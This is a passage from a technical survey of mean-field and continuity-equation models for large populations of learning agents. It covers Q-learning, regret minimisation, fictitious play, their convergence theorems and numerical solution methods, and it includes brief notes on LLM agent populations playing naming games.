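∂f(z, t)/∂t = ∫ [W(z|z′) f(z′, t) − W(z′|z) f(z, t)] dz′.

W(z|z′) is the rate at which agents at z′ move to z. The first term counts arrivals from everywhere else, and the second counts departures. This form allows jumps of any length. To get a continuity equation, Hu and colleagues assume that an agent at z′ moves to exactly z′ + v(z′)dt in a short time dt, which makes W a single spike. They then expand the equation.

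In one dimension the result takes two lines. The agents who end up in a small interval of width dz around z came from an interval around z − v dt, whose width was (1 − dt ∂v/∂z)dz. Hence

f(z, t + dt) = f(z − v dt, t)(1 − dt ∂v/∂z).

Expanding the first factor gives a change of −v ∂f/∂z − f ∂v/∂z per unit of time, which is −∂(f v)/∂z. The factor with ∂v/∂z accounts for agents bunching together or spreading out. Without it, the equation would not conserve the number of agents.

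### What the theorem requires

As in the Q-learning model, all agents must use the same rule with the same settings, which Hu and colleagues call homogeneity, but they may start with any values. The rule must also have the Markov property, meaning that an agent's next change depends only on its present z. Finally, v must be differentiable in z. A payoff that jumps when 60% of agents go to the bar is allowed, because this condition concerns only the agent's own z. A Q-learner that always plays its highest-valued action violates the condition, because its velocity jumps where two values are equal.

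Finally, each parameter vector must have exactly one payoff at each moment. Read literally, this condition excludes Q-learning, because two agents with the same Q-values can play different actions and earn different payoffs. Hu and colleagues still apply the theorem to Q-learners, using the expected change in Q-values as the single-agent equation.

The master equation shows why this works. An agent that chooses at random can move to m points, so W has m spikes, weighted by the choice probabilities. As in the test-function derivation, only the average displacement matters when steps are small. The derivation therefore needs only the weaker condition that agents with the same parameters face the same distribution of payoffs, drawn afresh each round.

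If two commuters have identical estimates but one lives farther from the bridge, this lasting difference makes her delays longer every day, and their average velocity describes neither of them. Hu and colleagues warn against applying the equation to structured or heterogeneous populations, or to methods that learn about joint actions.

### Gradient ascent

An agent that uses infinitesimal gradient ascent knows what every action pays and shifts its policy in the direction that raises its expected payoff. With two actions, the tracked variable is x, the probability of action 1. The expected payoff is xR_1 + (1 − x)R_2, so

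v = α(R_1(o) − R_2(o)).

The velocity does not depend on the agent's own x, so all agents move at the same speed and the density shifts without changing shape until it reaches 0 or 1. Agents accumulate at that boundary, and a solver has to keep them there. The update is the same whichever action the agent plays, so the one-payoff condition is not a problem here.

Hu and colleagues tested the theorem on gradient learners, Q-learners and Cross learners, which adjust their choice probabilities directly. In three games, the predicted mean probabilities followed the averages from 100 simulations of 1,000 agents. Comparing means does not test whether the predicted density has the right shape. In the bar game, they lowered the crowding threshold from 60% to 20% at time 40 and raised it to 50% at time 80. The predictions still held, and the gradient learners adjusted fastest.

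Another of the games was a product choice game with payoffs 0.5 + 1.5o_1 for Mac and 1.5(1 − o_1) for Windows, which puts the critical mass at one third. Starting from about 28% Mac, the gradient and Cross learners all ended up with Windows, but the Q-learners ended up with Mac. Hu and colleagues concluded that Q-learners are less sensitive to where they start. A good part of this comes from their choice of τ = 2. A population of Q-learners can rest only where every value equals its payoff, which here means

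o_1 = 1/(1 + exp(−τ(3o_1 − 1))).

At τ = 2 the only solution has about 98% of agents choosing Mac, so the population cannot settle on Windows. At τ = 5 it can, because there is a solution in which fewer than 1% choose Mac. The same reasoning explains why the Q-learners in the paper's public goods game stopped at a defection probability of about 0.7. Defecting in that game always yields 0.5 more than cooperating, and softmax choice with τ = 2 and a gap of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.73.

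Agents that see only the payoffs they actually receive have to estimate the gradient from samples. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* gives the velocity for such agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If x is the probability of cooperating,

v = 2αx²(1 − x)²ΔG,

where ΔG is the expected advantage of cooperating over a whole episode. Agents with x near 0 or 1 barely move. Suppose that partners stay together only after both have cooperated, and that an episode lasts two rounds. Then ΔG = b·Var − 2c, where Var is the variance of x across the population. Keeping a cooperative partner is worth something only if a replacement might be worse, so in a population of identical agents cooperation declines however large b is. The variance cannot exceed 1/4, so cooperation can grow only if b > 8c. (The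 paper prints b > 4c, which does not follow from its own formula for ΔG.) If the agents start spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance is 1/12 and the requirement rises to b > 24c. Longer episodes relax these limits.

### Regret minimisation

A regret-minimising agent compares what it earned with what its other actions would have earned. In 2022 Wang, Mu and colleagues, in *Modelling the Dynamics of Regret Minimization in Large Agent Populations*, modelled a version in which the agent averages these differences over all past rounds. Call the average for action a its regret ρ_a. The agent then applies softmax choice to its regrets instead of to action values. If it plays action j, its regret for action a changes at the expected rate

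V_j,a = [R_a(o) − R_j(o) − ρ_a]/t.

The 1/t appears because each new round counts for less in a longer average. The theorem permits this, since v may depend on time.

Wang and colleagues handle random actions directly, by counting arrivals and departures separately for each action played. But their printed equation has the velocity outside the derivative:

∂f/∂t = −Σ_j V_j·∇(p_j f).

The printed equation omits the bunching factor. With two actions, the total number of agents would therefore fall as 1/t², and 99% of them would disappear between t = 1 and t = 10. Moving V_j inside the derivative corrects the equation. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because the predictions matched simulations of 1,000 agents with 50 opponents per round, including the oscillations in rock–paper–scissors. A solver that lost agents at that rate would be very unlikely to produce such a match.

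The velocity also has a convenient property. Playing action j subtracts the same R_j from every regret, and softmax choice ignores a shift common to all of them. With two actions, the gap g = ρ_1 − ρ_2 therefore moves at the rate

(R_1(o) − R_2(o) − g)/t,

whatever the agent itself plays. For Q-learners the gap was not enough to predict the next step, but here it is, and one dimension replaces two. All agents' gaps also move towards the same target, so the differences between them shrink as 1/t.

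*Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives a continuity equation in conservation form for several interacting populations and finds that the variance of regrets falls as 1/t². The velocity in this equation uses the population's average regret in the current round, whereas the learning rule uses each agent's own. This makes the regrets approximate, but the error is the same for every action, so it cancels from the differences between actions' regrets. The conclusion that all agents in a population end up with the same policy therefore still holds. In simulations of a battle-of-the-sexes game with 100 agents in each population, the spread among agents was gone by step 14.

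### Fictitious play and the kinetic method

In fictitious play, an agent counts how often its opponents have played each action and chooses the best response to those frequencies. *Learning by Fictitious Play in Large Populations* (Perepelitsa, 2019) uses the kinetic method from the theory of gases to derive the density equation for agents who meet in random pairs.

The method starts from the joint density of all N agents' counts, which is exact but has 2N dimensions even with two actions. In each encounter two agents drawn at random play once, and each adds a small amount h to its count for the action the other one chose. Averaging over all possible pairs gives the change in the one-agent density f(x, t). This change depends on the two-agent density g(x, y, t), which says how often a randomly drawn pair has counts x and y. An equation for g would in turn need information about larger groups,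 so Perepelitsa closes the system by assuming

g(x, y, t) = f(x, t) f(y, t).

Two randomly drawn agents are independent. This assumption is plausible in a large population, where the same two agents rarely meet again, but it rules out coordination between particular agents.

The next step is to set the duration of each encounter to 2h/N, so that an agent plays about 1/h games per unit of time, and expand in h. The first-order terms form a continuity equation. The second-order terms add diffusion with strength proportional to h, which makes it a Fokker–Planck equation. The calculation includes random actions and random opponents from the start, so it does not require the one-payoff condition.

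Writing c_j for an agent's count of action j, the velocity is

v_j = o_j − μc_j,

where o_j is the share of agents whose best response is j and μ is the rate of forgetting. With perfect memory (μ = 0) every agent has the same velocity, and the density keeps its shape.

Perepelitsa checked this in a game where the payoff is 1 if the two players choose differently and 0 if they match. The 1,000 agents began with counts spread evenly over a square, from 0 to 1 for left and from 3 to 4 for right. They all expected their opponents to choose right, so at first they all chose left. At t = 20 the equation predicts a square of the same size centred on (12.001, 12.001), and the agents in a single simulation lay close to it. Random encounters should blur the square's edges only slightly. With h = 0.001, an agent receives about 11,500 increments to its left count, give or take 107, so the count scatters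 by about 0.11.

With forgetting, the velocity pulls the agents' counts together at rate μ, so the agents become alike. Hu, Soh and Piliouras (2023), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Multi-Population Learning in Network Games*, found the same outcome without forgetting, for agents that use softmax choice and track frequencies instead of counts. In their model, the velocity is the opponents' average policy minus the agent's belief, divided by a number that grows with time. The spread of beliefs always shrinks to zero, but the initial spread can affect which action the agents settle on. In one example, two populations played a stag hunt, where hunting stag together gives the highest payoff, and each started with a mean belief of 0.3 that the other would choose stag. The agents settled on hare when the initial variance was small and on stag when it was large.

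### Reinforcement by accumulated stimuli

Perepelitsa (2019), in *Adaptive Learning in Large Populations*, applied the kinetic method to a rule that Harley proposed in 1981 for animal behaviour. An agent keeps a running total s_j of the payoffs it has received from each action, and plays action j with probability p_j = s_j/Σ_k s_k. Payoffs cannot be negative. Each total also decays at rate μ towards a default level d_j. The velocity is

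v_j = p_j(s)R_j(o) + μ(d_j − s_j).

As in Q-learning, the factor p_j appears because only the action played brings in a payoff. But a payoff here always strengthens the action, even a disappointing one. With two actions and default levels of zero, an agent's probability of action 1 changes at the rate

p_1 p_2 (R_1 − R_2)/(s_1 + s_2).

So every agent moves towards the action with the higher current payoff. In the product choice game (with 0.5 added to both payoffs to keep them non-negative), the Mac share would rise from any starting point above 20%, without the temporary fall that Q-learners can show.

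If one action is always better, all agents learn it. If the game has a mixed equilibrium and memory is perfect, the population's average probability converges to the equilibrium value. Individual agents generally keep different policies, however, because learning no longer brings their policies closer together once both actions give the same payoff. With forgetting and positive default levels, all agents converge to the same mixed policy.

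Forgetting also speeds up learning. Without it, the totals grow indefinitely, so each new payoff matters less. When agents forget and the default levels are zero, the total settles at a level proportional to 1/μ, so the learning time should also be proportional to 1/μ. Perepelitsa ran 20 simulations of 100 agents for each value of μ tested, from 0.5 to 10, and measured how long it took for 90% of agents to choose the better action at least 90% of the time. A curve of the form constant/μ fitted these times well.

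### A checklist for a new rule

| Learner | Tracked numbers | Expected velocity | Dimensions for m actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-learning | Action values q_j | α p_j(R_j − q_j) | m |
| Gradient ascent, two actions | Probability x of action 1 | α(R_1 − R_2) | 1 |
| Regret minimisation | Regrets ρ_j | (R_j − Σ_k p_k R_k − ρ_j)/t | m, or m − 1 for the gaps |
| Fictitious play | Counts c_j | o_j − μc_j | m |
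| Accumulated stimuli | Totals s_j | p_j R_j + μ(d_j − s_j) | m |

For a rule that is not in the table:

1. List every number the agent uses to choose or to update, apart from constants and clocks that all agents share. Each one costs a dimension.
2. Look for savings. Probabilities add up to 1, which removes a dimension, and sometimes only gaps matter. Check that the gaps' expected changes really depend on nothing else.
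3. Average one update over the agent's own random choice and over its random opponents, and divide by the length of a round. This is the velocity.
4. Look for lasting differences between agents with the same numbers. An individual learning rate, for instance, can become an extra coordinate with zero velocity.
5. Check for jumps in the velocity and for boundaries where agents pile up.

If a Q-learner lowers its learning rate for an action each time it plays that action, its state must include a count as well as a value for each action. With two actions, the state then has four dimensions instead of two, and a grid with 100 points per dimension has 100 million points instead of 10,000.

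### When nobody has written down the rule

Language-model agents change their behaviour as their context fills up, but no known formula describes how. Researchers can still describe a population of these agents by tracking what is in their memory. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), pairs of agents play a naming game with two words. An agent's state S is the record of words it has recently said and heard. The probability q(S) that the agent says the first word replaces the unknown rule. One could estimate q(S) by prompting the model repeatedly with each record.

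*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) has an equation for the share x_k of agents with memory k:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j),

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. This is again gain minus loss. It does not turn into a continuity equation, because a new entry changes the memory abruptly and there is no small step to expand in. For most combinations of model and word pair, either consensus on one word was stable and consensus on the other unstable, or both were stable. The exceptions were old/young and less/more in large populations of Llama models, where the equation gave mixed states that kept changing over time. Direct simulations showed the same behaviour.

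The number of equations grows quickly as agents remember more rounds. If each round adds one word said and one word heard, an ordered record of five rounds has 4^5 = 1,024 possible contents, and a record of ten rounds has about a million. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) avoids this growth by sorting question-answering agents into three groups: correct, uncertain and hallucinating. Under stated conditions, its equation for the share of agents in each group has a single stable equilibrium, which predicts the long-run mix from any starting mix. But two "uncertain" agents may have read different messages and may respond differently to the next one, so the Markov property is itself an approximation for such broad groups.

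## What is lost by assuming infinitely many agents and tiny steps

The continuity equation for Q-learners rests on two limits. The large-population limit takes N to infinity, so that chance no longer affects the action shares. The small-step limit shrinks each correction to zero, so that every agent moves at its expected velocity. The derivations took both limits together, but they are separate assumptions. A billion agents with α = 0.1 are close to the large-population limit but not the small-step limit, while ten agents with α = 0.0001 are the reverse.

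### Many agents, ordinary steps

Let N be infinite and keep α at 0.1. The action shares are then exact averages, so nothing about the population as a whole is random, but each agent still jumps. An agent that arrives at q by playing action j had the value (q_j − αR_j)/(1 − α) for that action one round earlier, and its other values were the same as now. Call that earlier point q^(j). The density after the round is

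f_{t+1}(q) = Σ_j p_j(q^(j)) f_t(q^(j)) / (1 − α).

The jump equation divides by 1 − α because an update brings agents closer together in direction j. It is exact for any learning rate.

When steps are finite, agents who start alike drift apart because they happen to play different actions. If all agents in the product choice game start at (0, 0.4) with τ = 3, then after one round 23% are at (0.073, 0.4) and 77% are at (0, 0.425), and each group splits again in the next round. Hu and colleagues' claim that a population concentrated at one point stays at one point is therefore true only in the small-step limit. Adding agents does not prevent the splitting, since a larger population splits in the same proportions.

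### Random play, worked exactly

The size of this effect is easiest to see at τ = 0, where agents ignore their values and choose between two actions at random. The shares stay at one half, so the payoffs never change. If every agent's value for action 1 starts one unit away from the payoff and α = 0.1, the distance shrinks by a tenth each time the agent plays action 1. After 20 rounds it is 0.9^K, where K is the number of times the agent played action 1 and follows a binomial distribution with 20 trials and probability ½.

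According to the continuity equation, the distance shrinks at rate αp = 0.05, so after 20 rounds every agent's remaining distance is e^(−1) = 0.368. The true mean is 0.95^20 = 0.358. The mean of the squared distance is (½ + ½ × 0.81)^20 = 0.1358, so the standard deviation is 0.0855. The remaining distance is 0.53 for an agent that played action 1 six times and 0.23 for one that played it 14 times.

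The continuity equation therefore gets the mean nearly right and misses the spread completely. Smaller steps remove both errors:

| Learning rate α | Rounds | Mean remaining distance | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.316 | 0.229 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 0.358 | 0.0855 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 0.367 | 0.026 |
| Continuity equation | – | 0.368 | 0 |

The error in the mean falls roughly in proportion to α, but the spread falls only with the square root of α, so halving the spread requires learning about four times as slowly.

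The agents' values also spread along a curve, because an agent that played action 1 less often played action 2 more often. If both values start one unit from their payoffs, the product of the two remaining distances is 0.9^20 = 0.122 for every agent. The two distances have a correlation of −0.95, so the gap between the values varies more than either value does. If both actions have the same payoff, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.169. The gap has no effect while agents choose at random, but softmax choice depends only on it. If these agents now switched to softmax with τ = 3, one whose gap was a standard deviation from the average would choose its favoured action 62% of the time instead of 50%.

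### Putting the spread back

A diffusion term can restore most of the spread. In the formula from Leung and colleagues, an agent's own random choice adds a variance of α²p(1 − p)(r − q)² per round, which here is 0.0025 times the squared distance. Over 20 rounds the relative variance reaches about 0.05, so the predicted standard deviation is 0.368 × √0.05, or about 0.082, compared with a true value of 0.0855.

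For any number of actions, the equation becomes

∂f/∂t = −Σ_j ∂(v_j f)/∂q_j + ½ Σ_j Σ_k ∂²(C_jk f)/∂q_j∂q_k,

with

C_jj = α²p_j(1 − p_j)(R_j − q_j)²  and  C_jk = −α²p_j p_k(R_j − q_j)(R_k − q_k) for j ≠ k.

The terms C_jk are needed because an agent's values are correlated. With two actions, these terms confine the noise to a single direction at each point, so the random players lie along a curve. Without them, the population would spread into a cloud. Leung and colleagues' model outperformed the 2019 continuity equation in many cases, even when agents met very many opponents, and they credit this largely to the covariances.

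For agents that act in fixed rounds, the diffusion term contains the variance of the step, p(1 − p)(r − q)². The second-order term that the test-function derivation dropped contains the mean square of the step, p(r − q)². The change in the density over one round also has a second-order part, and including it subtracts the square of the mean step, which leaves the variance. In the random-play example, omitting this correction doubles the variance and raises the predicted standard deviation to about 0.116. The uncorrected term would be right for agents that act at random moments, on average once per unit of time. In the same example, the number of times such an agent plays action 1 has a variance of 10 instead of 5, and the exact standard deviation is 0.119.

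The factor ½ matters just as much. Leung and colleagues include it in their general formula but omit it from their printed equation for Q-learners, which, taken literally, doubles the variance. Geng and colleagues print the factor correctly.

### Noise from meeting few opponents

The noise from an agent's own random choices disappears once its estimates are right, because this noise is proportional to the squared error (R_j − q_j)². Noise from random opponents persists even then. In the stag hunt that Leung and colleagues used, hunting stag pays 3 if the opponent also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. Hunting hare pays 2 against a stag hunter and 1 against a hare hunter. If half the population hunts stag, both actions pay 1.5 on average, but against one random opponent the payoff has a standard deviation of 1.5 for stag and 0.5 for hare.

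A learner with α = 0.1 never stops reacting to these payoffs, so even after many plays its value for stag fluctuates with standard deviation 1.5 × √(α/(2 − α)), or 0.34. If it averages over 50 opponents per round, the standard deviation is 0.049. For hare, the two standard deviations are 0.11 and 0.016.

Softmax choice should turn this symmetric noise into a bias. An agent that has been unlucky with stag plays it less and so corrects its low estimate slowly, while a lucky agent plays it more and soon corrects its high estimate. Stag's payoff is noisier, so the bias is against stag even when both actions have the same average payoff. Leung and colleagues found that the number of opponents can change which outcome a population reaches, an effect that a model tracking only expected changes cannot show.

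### How much a finite population fluctuates

Even when every agent responds to the whole population, chance moves the action shares. If each of N agents chooses an action with probability p, its share has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = ½, this is 0.016 with 1,000 agents and 0.10 with 24. The noise is smaller when agents are committed to one action. If half of 1,000 agents choose Mac with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.05, the expected share is still one half, but the standard deviation falls to 0.007.

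With 1,000 agents, the error from random shares is minor compared with the error from finite steps. The payoff of a Mac rises one for one with the Mac share, and an agent with α = 0.1 averages over many rounds, so random shares add an error of at most about 0.004 to its value for Mac. The agent's own choices add an error of 0.0855 in the random-play example. With 24 agents, the error from random shares is about 0.023.

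The two kinds of noise also act differently. Randomness in an agent's own choices moves it relative to the others, while a random excess of Mac buyers raises the payoff for every Mac buyer. The population then moves together, so averaging over agents does not remove the effect. Hu and colleagues recommend their model for populations of at least hundreds of agents and warn that it may be inaccurate for dozens, which is consistent with these figures.

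### Few agents, tiny steps

The small-step limit does not require a large population. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) considers a fixed number of players, each with a mixed strategy. In every round all of them play, and one player chosen at random changes its strategy by an amount proportional to a small number b. If 1/b rounds count as one unit of time, a player's expected movement per unit stays about the same as b shrinks, while the variance of that movement is proportional to b. As b goes to zero, the random path converges to the solution of an ordinary differential equation.

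Slow learning thus averages out the chance events, including random shares, so a handful of very slow Q-learners can be described as points that each follow a smooth path. Their velocities can still differ from those in the continuity equation, because the average payoff over random shares need not equal the payoff at the average share. Suppose each agent in the El Farol bar game goes with probability 0.55, and the payoff of going drops from 1 to −1 at 60% attendance. In an infinite population, the payoff of going is always 1. Among 24 agents, attendance stays below 60% in only 70% of rounds, so the average payoff is 0.40. Lowering the learning rate does not remove this error, because it comes from the size of the population.

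### What the convergence theorems guarantee

The derivation relied on propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means that agents in a large population are nearly independent, not that they move erratically. Suppose N agents start with independent values from the same distribution. They influence one another through the shares, but as N grows, the later values of any fixed number of them, say three, approach independence, and the distribution of each approaches the one given by the limiting equation. McKean proved such results for diffusing particles in the 1960s, and the short coupling proof in Sznitman's lecture notes later became standard.

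The coupling proof pairs every agent with a fictitious twin in an infinite population, where the other agents' random behavior does not affect the twin. *Propagation of chaos and moderate interaction for a piecewise deterministic system* (2019) uses this method for particles that jump at random times. The particle and its twin jump together, and their new orientations agree as closely as possible. The proof then bounds how far apart they are after each jump.

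The same argument works for softmax Q-learners with a fixed learning rate and two actions. Give an agent and its twin the same random number for each choice. They play different actions only if the number falls between their two choice probabilities, and these differ by at most τ/4 times the distance between their values. Let d_t be the average distance after t rounds, B the largest possible error in a value, and L the steepest slope of a payoff as a function of the share. Then

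d_{t+1} ≤ (1 + αC)d_t + αL/(2√N),  with C = (τ/4)(2B + L).

The last term is the effect of the random shares, and the factor 1 + αC is how much existing differences can grow in one round. For any fixed number of rounds, the distance goes to zero in proportion to 1/√N. This justifies the jump equation at a fixed α, but getting from it to the continuity equation still requires small α.

The bound is nearly useless as a guide to how many agents one needs. In the product choice game with τ = 3, α = 0.1 and values between −1.5 and 1.5, C is about 5.6. The bound then requires about 100 million agents to guarantee an average distance below 0.1 after only 20 rounds, yet simulations of the game with 1,000 agents follow the predicted averages well.

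A related result, Dobrushin's stability estimate, applies after the small-step limit, when agents move deterministically. It uses the Wasserstein distance W₁, the average distance one would have to move agents to turn one distribution into another. If f and g are two solutions of the same equation, then

W₁(f_t, g_t) ≤ e^(Λt) W₁(f_0, g_0)

for some constant Λ. A finite set of agents, each moving at the velocity that the equation prescribes, is itself a solution, with a spike at each agent. The estimate therefore shows that a finite population stays close to the smooth density if it starts close to it.

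The exponential growth partly reflects how the learning dynamics behave. With τ = 10, the product choice game has one stable state in which nearly everyone owns a Mac and another in which nearly everyone owns Windows. Two populations that start almost alike, but on opposite sides of the boundary between these two states, end up far apart.

The initial distance between a finite population and the smooth density it is drawn from depends on the number of actions. If N agents are drawn at random and each tracks m numbers, one per action, the expected W₁ distance shrinks like N^(−1/2) for m = 1, almost as fast for m = 2, and like N^(−1/m) for m ≥ 3. Fournier and Guillin proved general bounds of this kind in 2015. With ten actions, halving the distance takes about 1,000 times as many agents. But the sampling error in each action share falls like N^(−1/2) for any number of actions, because the share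 is an average of a bounded function over the agents.

*Spatially Inhomogeneous Evolutionary Games* (Ambrosio, Fornasier and colleagues, 2018) proves a Dobrushin-type theorem for players who each have a position in space and a mixed strategy over a possibly infinite set of actions. The strategy evolves by a replicator equation and steers the player's movement. The main condition is that the payoff and movement functions are Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a constant times the change in their input. Under this condition, every initial distribution with a finite mean distance from the origin has exactly one solution in which the players follow the velocities that their own distribution generates. The distance between two solutions grows at most exponentially, and the N-player system converges to the continuous one if the initial distributions do.

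The mixed strategies in this theorem change at their expected rates, so the proof does not cover noise from individual choices. It also does not require a smooth initial density. In the small-step limit, a set of spikes is a valid solution, although Hu and colleagues warn that their model may be inaccurate if the density of Q-values is not smooth.

### Which games satisfy the conditions

Softmax Q-learning in the product choice game satisfies the conditions required by these arguments. The choice probabilities are Lipschitz, with a constant proportional to τ, and the payoffs are linear in the shares. The values stay in a bounded region, so the product p_j(q)q_j in the velocity is Lipschitz too. Ambrosio and colleagues note that their proof depends only on the Lipschitz property of the interaction and the geometry of the space. The Lipschitz constants grow with τ, and there is no finite constant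 for agents that always choose the highest value.

None of the theorems above applies to the El Farol bar game, because its payoff jumps. When attendance rises from 59.9% to 60.1%, the payoff of going drops from 1 to −1, and no constant multiple of the change in attendance can bound such a jump.

The equation can still make sense at the 60% threshold if the payoff there is redefined. Attendance tends to rise below 60% and fall above it, so the population is pushed towards the threshold from both sides. Once it arrives, no smooth path satisfies the original equation. A natural repair is to let attendance stay at 60% and give the bar an effective payoff between −1 and 1. With τ = 3 and a payoff of 0 for staying home, agents go 60% of the time if they value going at 0.135, which requires the bar's payoff to be 1 in about 57% of rounds and −1 in the rest.

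If crowding made the bar better instead of worse, attendance would move away from the threshold. Two populations with almost equal attendance, on either side of it, could then separate at once, and the equation might have more than one solution from the same starting density. A payoff that jumps at a fixed time does not cause this problem. In the version of the product choice game where the payoff of Windows changes after round 10, one can solve the equation up to the change and restart it from the density reached.

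### Convergence without small steps

If agents have finitely many states, the large-population limit alone leads to a deterministic equation. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (Grassi, 2026) proves this for a class of games also studied in *Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-time Finite-state Mean Field Games* (Pedroso, Agazzi and colleagues, 2025). Each player has a state, such as a battery level, and a rule that assigns an action to every state. At random times the player acts, which may change the state, or reconsiders the rule. The rates at which players switch rules must be Lipschitz functions of the payoffs and of the distribution of players.

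A switch can be a big change for the player, but it moves only 1/N of the population from one category to another. The small steps required for a deterministic limit therefore come from the size of the population. Grassi uses a theorem by Kurtz to show that, over any fixed period, the fractions of players in each category converge in probability to the solution of an ordinary differential equation.

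Grassi tested the rate of convergence in a model of mobile devices that choose how much power to transmit with. More power speeds up transmission but drains the battery and interferes with other devices. The simulations used 20 population sizes from 100 to 10,000, with five runs each. Over ten repetitions of the whole experiment, the largest error during a run fell roughly as N to the power −0.48 ± 0.03, where N is the number of devices. This is close to the theoretical exponent of −0.5. In the fitted curves, the error is about 0.10 for 100 devices and 0.01 for 10,000.

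These players compare rules by payoffs they already know, whereas Q-learners have to estimate theirs. One could round Q-values to a finite grid, and a similar argument would support a jump equation on that grid, but not the continuity equation, because individual steps would remain large.

A theorem that holds over any fixed period does not rule out an eventual switch from one state to another. In the product choice game with τ = 10, an infinite population that settles on Macs stays there. In a finite population, every agent has some chance of choosing Windows in every round, so a long enough run of these choices eventually moves the population to the other state. In a large population, this can take far too long to matter.

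### When large steps destabilise learning

Noise is not the only thing that goes wrong with large steps. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, in *Heterogeneity, Reinforcement Learning and Chaos in Population Games*, study a model without any randomness at the population level. Infinitely many agents choose between two routes, and the cost of each route is proportional to the number of agents on it. Agents of type i choose the first route with probability x_i and update it by the multiplicative weights rule,

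x_i ← x_i / [x_i + (1 − x_i) exp(a_i(x̄ − b))],

where a_i is the type's learning rate, x̄ is the share of all agents on the first route, and b is the share at which both routes cost the same. Agents move away from the first route when it is too crowded and towards it when it is not.

In discrete time x̄ can overshoot b, whereas in continuous time it would approach b smoothly because the agents slow down as they get close. Suppose all agents are alike, with a = 12 and b = 0.3, and start with 35% on the first route. In the next four rounds the share is 23%, 41%, 15% and 51%, so each swing is larger than the last.

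Bielawski and colleagues prove that x̄ converges to b if every learning rate is below 8. This bound comes from the update, which lowers an agent's log-odds ln(x/(1 − x)) by a(x̄ − b), where a is the learning rate. Near equilibrium, with identical agents, each update multiplies a small deviation in the log-odds by 1 − ab(1 − b), so the deviation shrinks only if ab(1 − b) < 2. Since b(1 − b) is at most ¼, this condition holds for every b when a is below 8. For b = 0.3 the limit is about 9.5. Individual agents can end up with different policies, depending on where they started.

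Slow learners can compensate for fast ones. In one of the paper's examples, half the agents learn three times as fast as the other half. By the same calculation, the equilibrium loses stability only when the two learning rates reach about 4.6 and 13.7.

If the two routes have different cost functions, so that b is not ½, sufficiently high learning rates lead to chaos. There are cycles of every length, and populations that start close together can follow very different paths. Earlier work found the same transition in populations of identical agents. Averaged over many rounds, the costs of the two routes are still equal and match their equilibrium values. An equilibrium calculation would therefore predict average travel costs correctly but be almost useless for predicting the next day's traffic.

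Adding a diffusion term to the continuity equation doesn't help here, because the swings do not come from noise. Instead, the population must be followed round by round. Typical Q-learners are well within the stable range. Suppose two actions are equally popular at equilibrium, and let k be the drop in an action's payoff advantage as its share rises from 0 to 1. Near equilibrium, overshooting grows only if kτ > 4(4/α − 1). With a learning rate of α = 0.1 and τ = 3, that requires k > 52, in games where payoffs are usually around 1. The El Farol bar game is the exception, because its payoff jumps at the threshold. In a large population, attendance keeps crossing 60% at any learning rate, although the swings shrink as α does.

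## Solving the equation and reading off the outcome

The continuity equation for Q-learners has no general closed-form solution, because the payoffs that move the density depend on the density. A computer can solve it easily when there are few actions. Which method solves it with the least computation depends on how much the agents differ at the start.

### When all agents start alike

Agents who start with the same values all have the same velocity, so in the small-step limit the density remains a single point. As Hu and colleagues showed in 2022, the equation then reduces to m ordinary differential equations, one for each action:

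dq_j/dt = α p_j(q)(R_j(o) − q_j), with o_j = p_j(q).

The share of agents choosing an action is now the probability that each agent chooses it. A solver computes these probabilities from the values, uses them to compute the payoffs, updates the values slightly, and repeats. A time step of one round is usually short enough.

Suppose every agent in the product choice game starts at (0, 0.4) with τ = 3. The Mac share is 23.1%, which is above the critical mass, and the payoff is 0.731 for Mac and 0.653 for Windows. The two velocities are v_1 = 0.169α and v_2 = 0.194α, so the estimate for Windows rises faster and the Mac share starts to fall even though Mac has the higher payoff. Two equations are therefore enough to produce the kind of temporary fall that Hu and colleagues saw in a population with varied values.

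The same equations can describe a game among a few players if each player has its own set of them. Hu and colleagues proposed this extension but left it for later work.

### Following a sample of points

When agents differ, one can follow a sample of M weighted points through the space of values. The points represent the initial density, and their weights add up to 1. Each step takes the weighted average of the points' choice probabilities to get the action shares, computes the payoffs, and moves every point by its velocity times the length of the step.

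The path of such a point is a characteristic of the equation. In *Convergence order of upwind type schemes for transport equations with discontinuous coefficients*, Delarue, Lagoutière and Vauchelet (2016) define the solution at time t as the initial distribution with every point carried along its characteristic up to time t.

The method resembles an agent-based simulation without the randomness, since each point changes all its values by the expected amount. One run is therefore enough, and the starting points need not be random. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, the initial values follow two bell-shaped distributions between −1.5 and 1.5, with means of −0.5 for Mac and 0 for Windows. Cutting each distribution into 30 equally likely slices and placing a point at every combination gives 900 points, which take about as much computation per round as one simulation of 900 agents.

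Regular placement needs far more points as the number of actions grows, and ten actions would need 30^10. Random placement avoids this because the sampling error in the shares still falls as 1/√M.

The points give the action shares directly. To know the density as well, a solver has to carry one more number per point, because f changes along a path at the rate −f ∇·v. For two actions under softmax choice,

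∇·v = α[τ p_1 p_2 (R_1 − q_1 + R_2 − q_2) − 1].

Where this expression is negative, neighbouring agents crowd together. It is always negative for agents who overrate both products, so optimistic starting values make a population more uniform from the first round. Agents who underrate both can spread out at first, so pessimistic starting values can make the population more varied for a while. For example, for a small group near (−1.5, −1.5), with τ = 3, α = 0.05 and half the population choosing Mac, the square bracket is 2.2, so the area that the group occupies grows by about 11% per round.

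### Dividing the space into cells

The third method divides the space of values into a fixed grid and counts the agents in each cell. Hu and colleagues used a method of this kind, finite differences, to solve their 2019 model. A poorly chosen grid method can lose agents or produce negative densities, but the upwind scheme avoids both problems.

In one dimension, divide the line into cells of width h, and let M_i be the fraction of agents in cell i and v_i the velocity at its centre. During a step of length Δt, the scheme moves a fraction

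c_i = |v_i| Δt / h

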